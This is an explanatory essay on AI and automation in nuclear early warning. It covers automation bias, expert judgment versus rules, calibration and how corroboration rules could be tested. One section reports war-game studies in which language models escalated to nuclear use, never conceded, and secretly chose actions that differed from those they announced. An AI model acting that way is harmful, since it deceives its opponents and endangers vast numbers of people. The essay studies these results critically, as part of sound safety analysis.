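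Explaining how an automated aid works has a disappointing record. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an aid that advised them which way to maneuver, and half of them had a version that showed more of its workings. That half followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that openness did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Across both groups, people followed wrong advice less often than right advice, 57% against 75%, so they noticed some of the errors. A specific reason for doubt, such as "no radar track at the predicted time," may be more useful than a description of how the software works, because the officer can check it by telephoning the radar site.

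There is better evidence for asking operators to judge first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think before accepting an answer, including one that had them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice, although people liked them less. All of Horowitz and Kahn's participants judged first, so there was no comparison group to test whether doing so helped.

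Letting people request the machine's opinion is a weaker version of the same idea. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who could choose whether to see the computer's marks asked for them on only 34% of trials. When they asked, they missed about as many cancers as when the marks appeared automatically. This design would not work for attack warning, because an officer who never asked would never receive the alarm.

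Judging first takes time, but an officer could do it in the few minutes between the satellite report and the first radar data. The officer could look at the satellite data, record a probability of attack and note what the radar should show if the attack is real. When the radar result arrives, the screen could show it beside the officer's estimate. But people tend to defend a judgment once they have made it, so an officer who has recorded a low probability of attack might be slow to accept radar evidence of a real one. Any trial of the method would have to count missed attacks as carefully as false alarms.

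## Does doubt need judgment that no rule or AI model can supply?

Asking an officer to judge an alarm before seeing the computer's answer makes sense only if the officer's judgment adds something. Many writers on nuclear weapons think it adds something essential. Keating suggests that people who insist on keeping a human in the loop are picturing someone like Petrov.

People often conflate the claim that machines cannot weigh context as well as people can with the claim that machines bear no responsibility for what they do. The first claim is about accuracy, so a good enough machine would refute it. Greater accuracy would not change the second, because even a warning program that had never made a mistake could not be held responsible for starting a war.

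### Context that nobody can list in advance

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) favors some uses of automation in nuclear operations, but argues that people interpret warning signs using context that is hard to capture in rules or a machine-learning model. An analyst writing such rules would not know which signs come before a surprise nuclear attack, because nobody has observed one. A machine-learning system would have no examples to learn from, so at best it could report that something was unusual. Even a complete list of signs might not be enough, since a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing because it fears being struck.

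The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more generally in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a program that follows rules needs a rule for deciding which facts are relevant, then another for deciding when that rule applies, and so on without end. The story about Khrushchev in 1960, true or not, illustrates this problem. No programmer would have written a rule about the Soviet leader's travel plans, but an officer could see at once why they mattered.

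This argument is weaker against today's language models than against the programs Dreyfus had in mind. A model given the day's news could probably connect Khrushchev's visit with the alarm without any rule about travel. Agahi still doubts that AI systems have the political and military understanding to tell whether a launch is a threat. Citing a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), she warns that AI assessments could influence decisions while leaving out important information or uncertainty. But an officer's assessment can leave things out too, and a model can lack context because nobody provided it. If the President has just spoken to the Russian leader, neither a model nor a junior officer will have that information unless someone passes it on.

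The lack of examples is harder to fix. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A model could learn from decades of peacetime data that Russian bombers rarely leave their bases in large numbers. In a crisis they might leave for many reasons, including fear of an American attack, and the model's training data would contain few examples of any of them.

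The Soviet Union once tried to assess the political context by computer. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the KGB developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and calculate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking a first-strike advantage. The results then reinforced that belief, and the leaders may have trusted them more than other analysis because many had trained as engineers. The people who chose the inputs added no better understanding of the political context than the program provided.

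Horowitz and colleagues suggest leaving more of the interpretation to people. Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike," which were conclusions, when the satellite had only measured a flash. Reporting a flash would have been more accurate and less likely to cause automation bias, but an officer needs time to work out what a flash means.

### Skill that officers cannot put into words

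Petrov spoke of a gut feeling. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell." He noted that people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognize situations from long experience and respond without consulting rules. If they are right, an engineer who interviewed Petrov and programmed every reason he gave would still miss part of his skill.

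Polanyi's point no longer shows that a machine cannot have such a skill. Face-recognition software learns from labeled pictures without being told how people recognize faces. But it needs many examples with the right answers attached, and so do people. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only when the situation has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

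A warning officer meets those conditions for false alarms but not for attacks. NORAD's officers evaluated 255 possible threats in 1983 and could find out afterward what had caused many of them. An experienced officer's feeling that a display looks like a computer fault may therefore reflect real skill. The feeling that the Americans would not attack in this way has no such basis, because no officer has ever checked it against an actual attack. Software could learn to recognize faults from the same records, but it would also lack experience with attacks.

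Intuition may also be a poor guide to very large harms. In an earlier book chapter, Slovic and Lin distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking and find serious drawbacks in both. They consider fast thinking especially problematic when people try to understand a crisis on a scale they have never experienced.

### Simple rules often beat experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending by prisoners. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analyzed 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially better in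 only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and the formula usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it was based on. The formula applied the same weights to the evidence every time, while the clinician's judgment varied from day to day. Two warning officers, or one officer at noon and at 3 a.m., might also respond differently to the same display.

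Meehl knew that a rule can miss something obvious. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would ignore the formula. The broken leg is a good reason to do so because it is easy to verify, almost settles the question and is too rare for the formula to include.

Warning officers have found useful facts that the computer raising the alarm did not use. For example, a sensor site told NORAD by telephone that its own display was clear, which was quick to check and nearly decisive. Petrov's knowledge that his system was new and unreliable was a weaker reason for doubt, because it made a false alarm more likely but did not come close to ruling out an attack.

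Experts may find too many exceptions to a rule. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that when clinicians were free to override a rule, they made more wrong changes than correct ones. Suppose a rule is right in 90 of 100 cases. An expert who overrides it five times and is right four of those times raises the total to 93. An expert who overrides it 20 times and is right six times lowers the total to 82.

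Meehl's evidence comes from decisions with thousands of known outcomes, so it applies better to diagnosing sensor faults than to recognizing attacks. Dawes partly addressed this problem in 1979 by showing that rules often work well even if they weight all evidence equally. An engineer may not need past attacks to know that a radar track makes an attack more likely and that a failed self-test makes it less likely. A program that added up such evidence would at least be consistent, but its threshold for declaring an attack could still be badly wrong.

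### Moral reluctance and who sets it

Some refusals may not have been judgments about evidence. Sankaran quotes Petrov as saying that he "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war." He compares Petrov with Leonard Perroots, an American general. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, Perroots faced signs that parts of the Soviet forces had gone on unusual alert, but he recommended against raising American readiness. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed."

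Sankaran's comparison hides that Petrov's alarm was false, while the Soviet activity that Perroots learned about was real. Perroots showed restraint despite accurate information, and by the board's account he did not understand how worried Moscow was, so his being right does not show that his judgment was good.

Machines have no such reluctance unless someone programs it in. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that a nuclear threat backed by an automatic launch system may therefore be easier to believe, since the irrationality or enormous cost of launching would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the public, using a story in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO to stay out. All three experiments gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective.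 The results show that people expect human reluctance to hold back a launch, but they don't show that it would. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they are not recommending such systems, and their *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) warns that governments may be tempted to build them.

Their phrase about programming also suggests a reply. Engineers can make a program reluctant to recommend launch by setting a high penalty for false alarms, like the one that gave a 99.9% launch threshold in the earlier example. On the crisis day, matching satellite and radar reports made an attack about 99.7% likely, which is below that threshold, so the program would still recommend waiting. It would apply the same threshold no matter how frightened its users were.

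Human reluctance to use nuclear weapons is not steady. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American deaths. In one group, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and in a separate group, 27.6% supported one that would kill two million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the research article on these experiments, adds that people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose.

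The participants were choosing whether to use a nuclear weapon in a war, not whether to believe a warning, and few of them had any military responsibility. The results still weaken the case for relying on moral feeling as a safeguard, because participants' feelings barely changed with a twentyfold difference in deaths but did change with the options they were offered. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI would not solve this problem. They want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

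A programmed penalty has a different weakness: someone chooses the number. A government that wanted faster launches could lower it on every console overnight. Persuading hundreds of officers to feel less reluctant would take longer, and one of them might refuse. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike to take more risks with automation, so the governments most likely to choose a low penalty may be those whose officers' reluctance matters most. But outsiders could at least argue about a published number, while they can't see how reluctant an officer is.

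### Responsibility for a machine's verdict

Even a well-chosen penalty only imitates the effect of feeling responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap," in which nobody controls the machine's behavior well enough to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for something neither could predict, and pointless to blame the machine.

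People can more reasonably answer for a corroboration rule than for a weapon that learns, because those who wrote and approved the rule can know in advance what it will do with a given set of readings. Answering for a large AI model is harder, since the people who approve it can't list its outputs in advance.

Keeping a person in charge does not automatically close the gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. An officer who has one minute and sees a single verdict could be in that position. Responsibility is most useful when it changes what people do, as it did for Skitka's students. For it to change what the officer does, the officer needs evidence and enough time to examine it.

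Accountability can also make officers less careful. Those who expect punishment for missing an attack but not for passing on a false alarm have a personal reason to pass on every alarm. Whether accountability makes them more careful therefore depends on what their superiors punish.

### An adviser that always argues for a false alarm

Sankaran proposed an algorithm to give decision makers some of Petrov's doubt. He argued that American warning systems already help with the stress of too much information and too little time, but do less about the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The algorithm, trained on past false alerts, would therefore generate reasons during an alert to think that no attack was happening, drawing on more than the technical data.

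Such a program could search for known causes of error much faster than a person, and many of these checks don't require understanding how an enemy thinks. It could check whether the sun was in the position that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm, whether anyone was running an exercise, whether a country had announced a launch, and whether a communications line had produced similar errors before. Agahi likewise suggests using AI to spot sensor readings that indicate broken equipment.

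As with the size check, engineers cannot learn from past false alerts how often a real attack would look the same. An enemy can attack on a day with sunlit clouds, so engineers would also need records of real missile tests and simulated attacks to find out how often each harmless explanation is also plausible when the missiles are real.

If an adviser is built to argue "false alarm" every time, its verdict provides no evidence, because it would be the same during an attack. Its arguments can still be informative if good ones are easier to find when the alarm is false. The table uses invented figures for three versions of the adviser and starts from the 78% chance of attack on the crisis day.

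| What the adviser produces | Finds a good argument in false alarms | Finds one in real attacks | Chance of attack if it finds one | Chance of attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict "false alarm," every time | 100% | 100% | 78% | Never happens |
| Facts that an officer can check | 80% | 20% | 48% | 94% |
| The most persuasive case possible | 99% | 95% | 78% | 95% |

An AI adviser is by far the most useful when it reports facts that officers can check. It is also useful when it has a record of every past cause of false alarms and can't find one that fits, because the officer then has more reason to worry. Making the adviser more persuasive would destroy most of its value, because it would then sound convincing during a real attack as well. Engineers would make it more persuasive if they trained it on whether officers believed it.

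A warning center could have one program look for evidence of a fault and another look for evidence of an attack. Research on persuasion suggests that this opposition could help. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to answer questions about stories they had not read, with help from human experts who had read them. When one expert argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, people were right 74% of the time. When two experts argued for opposite answers, people were right 84% of the time. But the people in the experiment had much more time than a warning crew would have, and a program that argues that an attack is under way could frighten the crew into believing it.

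### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have not published tests of Sankaran's adviser on real warning data, but they have put language models in command of imaginary countries. In an early experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave helpfully and safely.

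Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers for 329 turns across 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

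| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations, but this figure is not the rate of nuclear use. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

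Payne's design exaggerates some of this. He included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and 86% of games had at least one accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only escalate a crisis. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, so the only deliberate one was Gemini's. But the accidents can't explain why no model ever conceded anything, because the models were free to do so.

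Payne also could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story, because he gave the leaders personalities, including a taste for risk, and built the deadlines into particular scenarios. No human group played the same games. Newer models, which may behave differently, have replaced the three he tested.

Even a flawless war game would be weak evidence about how a model would judge a sensor report, because the models in Payne's games had to decide how to win, while a warning officer has to decide whether a report is true. A model could play a ruthless president and still estimate accurately whether a bright spot is a rocket. The games' deadlines also gave a side that was losing when time ran out little to lose by gambling, but a missile's predicted arrival time doesn't reward an officer for believing an alarm.

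The models' predictions are closer to what a warning system needs, because the models had to infer an opponent's intentions from past behavior. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But the models made their worst mistakes just before sudden attacks. Gemini wrote that an opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted restraint anyway and lost to a nuclear attack. An officer who has seen hundreds of false alarms could make the same mistake.

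### Do models know when they are unsure?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A warning program must be well calibrated to decide when to abstain. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also learn to predict which questions they would get right, but those predictions were less reliable on new kinds of task.

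Training can make calibration worse. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on one test grew from under one percentage point to about seven after the company trained it to be a better assistant. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that common tests encourage models to guess, because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know." The same year, *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on questions that had no good answer, such as those that left out necessary information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and a developer who rewarded abstention could probably do better.

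A model can also recognize uncertainty and fail to act on it. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that "time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations." Six turns later, facing what might be its last chance, it chose a large nuclear campaign. A warning system should therefore not rely on a model to hold back when it reports uncertainty. Ordinary software could instead apply the abstention rule to the model's stated probability.

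That would work only if the probability were accurate, and nobody can check this for nuclear attack. NORAD evaluated 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983, and none was an attack. If each one had a 0.1% chance of being real, about one attack would have been expected, and the chance of none would have been 37%. If each had a 0.001% chance, the chance of none would have been 99%. Seven years without an attack are therefore less than three times as likely under a model that gives the second estimate as under one that gives the first, although the first estimate of the danger is a hundred times higher. Officers' estimates, including Petrov's 50/50, are no easier to check.

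## How could anyone test a rule for an attack that has never happened?

No large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so engineers can't check a corroboration rule against real attacks, just as nobody can check an officer's estimate of the odds. They have a few well-documented false alarms and many routine rocket launches to learn from. This evidence helps them find out how a rule handles faults, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often the rule would dismiss a real attack.

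### What quiet years prove

Suppose a warning system runs for *n* years without a false alarm. If false alarms happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of getting none is e^(−*λn*). That chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, so

95% upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3/*n*

Twenty years without a false alarm therefore rule out only rates above 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. A single false alarm in that time would raise the bound to about 0.24. Showing that a two-sensor rule wrongly confirms an attack less than once a century would take 300 years without a false confirmation. Showing that it does so less than once in 10,000 years, the rate in the earlier example with independent sensors, would take 30,000.

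The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. Twenty peaceful years are weak evidence about the rate during a crisis, and data from before a major software update may no longer apply.

Missed attacks are harder to rule out because there are no real attacks to test the rule on. If a rule recognized all of 300 simulated attacks, its miss rate would probably be below 1%, but only for attacks like the simulated ones.

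### Why more testing is not enough

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. In one of their examples, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

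Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to project how failure rates would keep falling as programmers removed bugs. Finding the last bug programmers had to remove would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove independence but can never prove it for extremely reliable software. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two or more fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence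 would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold. Anyone who declares separate infrared and radar models independent after a few years of testing risks the same error.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and that a computer can test quickly are an exception, and a corroboration rule might be one of them. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD's officers evaluated about 143 possible threats a year. At that rate, showing that a rule would wrongly confirm an attack less than once in 10,000 years would take about 4.3 million test cases without an error. A computer could run them in five days at a tenth of a second each. But NORAD would need 30,000 years to collect that many real cases, so nearly all of them would have to come from a simulator.

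Some specialists are less pessimistic about measuring reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels. One wrong confirmation a century would count as only moderate reliability on Butler and Finelli's scale. Demonstrating even that rate would take about 43,000 error-free cases, so the claim would still depend partly on simulation.

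### Five ways to test a rule

| Method | Good evidence about | Weak evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past alarms | Faults that have already happened | New faults and real attacks |
| Simulating attacks | Attacks that planners expect | Attacks that nobody imagined |
| Injecting faults | Broken sensors, links and computers | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Having a team try to defeat the rule | Weaknesses that a skilled opponent could find | How often a real enemy would succeed |
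| Running new software beside the old | Everyday performance on live data | Performance in a crisis or an attack |

Routine launches are the nearest thing to a live test of dual phenomenology. When a satellite and a radar can both detect a rocket, engineers can check whether the software matches the two tracks and measure how long it takes. Strategic Command already scores the performance of its theater warning system. According to Hayes, its evaluators use ten measures, which the released copy of the instruction leaves out. He thinks they include the time needed to get reports from both kinds of sensor. If an operator fails to report a missile that meets the reporting criteria, the command counts that as a "mission failure."

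Simulated attacks are meant to help prevent false alarms, but they can also cause them. Test data caused false alarms at a Soviet radar site in 1978 and at NORAD in 1979. Podvig describes another Soviet case, in March 1979, when the system processed an American missile's path, used for calibration, as if it were real. Strategic Command's operators mark drills in voice reports by saying "exercise" three times, but software needs stronger protection. The safest arrangement is to run tests on a copy of the system that has no connection to live displays.

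Fault injection means deliberately corrupting data or disabling equipment to see how a system responds. It would have been useful in June 1980, when programmers changed NORAD's software to recognize the error caused by a faulty chip. They could have changed random zeros to twos in a copy of the system and checked whether the new software detected them. Instead, they found out that the software didn't recognize the error only when the real fault returned.

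A team that tries to defeat the rule should know exactly how it works, since an enemy might. The team should also test what an intruder could do from inside a shared computer, where it is easiest to make false satellite and radar reports match each other. The United States already uses "red teams" to challenge its yearly assessments of nuclear warheads. The law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command to assess every type of weapon in the stockpile.

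Running new software beside the old, without giving the new software any authority, tests it on real noise and real faults. At 143 evaluations a year, a year without an error would show only that the software probably errs in fewer than about 2% of such cases. Disagreements between the two systems are more informative, because investigators can find out which was right. Crews should not see the new software's verdicts during the trial, because they might influence the decisions they are meant to be compared with. A good result may not carry over to a war. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in novel ones.

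### Replaying the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A simple set of rules for a replay might contain three checks:

1. **Second sensor.** Confirm an attack only if a working satellite and a working radar both report it through their own data links. Until the missiles should have reached the radar beam, answer "too early to tell."
2. **Size.** Doubt a report of five or fewer missiles, but only after several minutes, when a large attack should have become visible.
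3. **Data consistency.** Doubt a report if command posts receive different missile counts, or if the counts change in a way that a real launch could not produce.

| Alarm | Second sensor | Size | Data consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Catches it at once | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| 3 June 1980 | Catches it at once | Misses it | Catches it within minutes |
| September 1983 | Catches it after about 15 minutes | Catches it after several minutes | Misses it |

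The 1979 test data would have passed the size check and probably the consistency check, since no public account mentions conflicting counts. The second-sensor check would have exposed the false alarm immediately because the satellites had detected none of the launches on the display.

The June 1980 alarm fails the second-sensor check for the same reason. It also fails the consistency check, because the command posts received different counts. The size check doesn't help, because the display soon showed 200 missiles.

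The consistency check would have missed the 1983 false alarm because the error came before the computer produced its count, so every command post could have received the same wrong number. Podvig writes that a Soviet commission reportedly blamed software that processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The second-sensor check would have caught the error, but only after missiles from Montana should have appeared on Soviet radar. The size check would have given an answer sooner.

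### Why the perfect score means little

The second-sensor check catches all three false alarms, and each of the other checks catches one. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because they are based on the same alarms. The threshold of five missiles comes from Petrov's alarm, and the consistency check looks for the kind of inconsistency officers noticed in 1980. A rule that dismissed every alarm in June, September and November would also catch all three, but it would dismiss about a quarter of real attacks.

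Even if engineers had written the rules beforehand and the three alarms were a random sample, the result would prove little. A rule that let 63% of false alarms through would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

A fairer test uses cases that the rules' designers did not consult. In January 1978, training data at a Soviet radar site set off an alarm by showing an attack from China. Soviet warning satellites did not formally enter service until 1982, so the second-sensor check could not have confirmed an attack. It would have stopped this false alarm, but it would also have stopped a warning of a real attack from China.

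The Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, so a satellite and a radar could both have detected them. The size check would have correctly raised doubts that such a small launch was an attack, but it would also have raised doubts about a real attack of that size.

Few publicly known alarms are left for such tests, and anyone designing a rule has probably read about them. The records of NORAD's 999 evaluations would be a much better source, if they survive. Engineers could also pair each false alarm with a simulated attack that looks the same at first. For the 1983 alarm, they would simulate an attack with five missiles from one base. A rule would get credit only for telling the two apart, so one that dismissed every alarm would score no better than chance.

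### Who could require such tests?

A nuclear fail-safe review examines a country's nuclear weapons and related systems to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. According to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024), an American commission recommended more than 50 safety measures in 1992, and a defense law for fiscal year 2022 ordered a new independent review. The Pentagon's plan for that review included warning and attack assessment systems, so corroboration rules were within its scope.

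The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The page's examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks, safety switches and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. These guard against unauthorized or accidental use, but none would stop a President from acting on a false warning.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called on every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take AI into account. It warned that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that engineers can adequately test and validate the technology. It also considers a human decision insufficient if the person relies on AI-generated assessments or has too little time to question them. NTI (2025), an earlier report based on interviews with 32 experts, raised the same concern about unreliable information.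 Countries can conduct these reviews without a treaty, but without one nobody can require them to.

US law deals mainly with human control. Under Section 1638 of the defense law for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The wording quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions, as well as the validation of messages from command authorities. These protections apply to orders sent down the chain of command and don't cover warnings sent up it. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning.

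Other laws create bodies or procedures that could examine a corroboration rule. One requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command and control could withstand cyberattacks, according to Justia's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the fiscal 2026 defense law includes a general framework for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models.

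Congress is considering more rules on human control, including a Senate provision that would keep people in charge of decisions to use lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the annual defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

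The United States and China made a similar commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these laws or statements requires a second sensor or other corroboration before a warning reaches a leader. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that an AI mistake could still cause a disaster even if humans control the launch decision, because people can rely on AI too much. A President who ordered a launch after seeing only a fused score of 99.9% would satisfy a requirement for a human decision.

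A corroboration requirement would be easier to test. Inspectors could feed a false satellite report into an isolated copy of the system, leave the radar data empty, and see whether the screen displayed "confirmed." They could then disable the radar and check whether the system reported that it could not confirm the attack, instead of treating the missing data as evidence of a false alarm.
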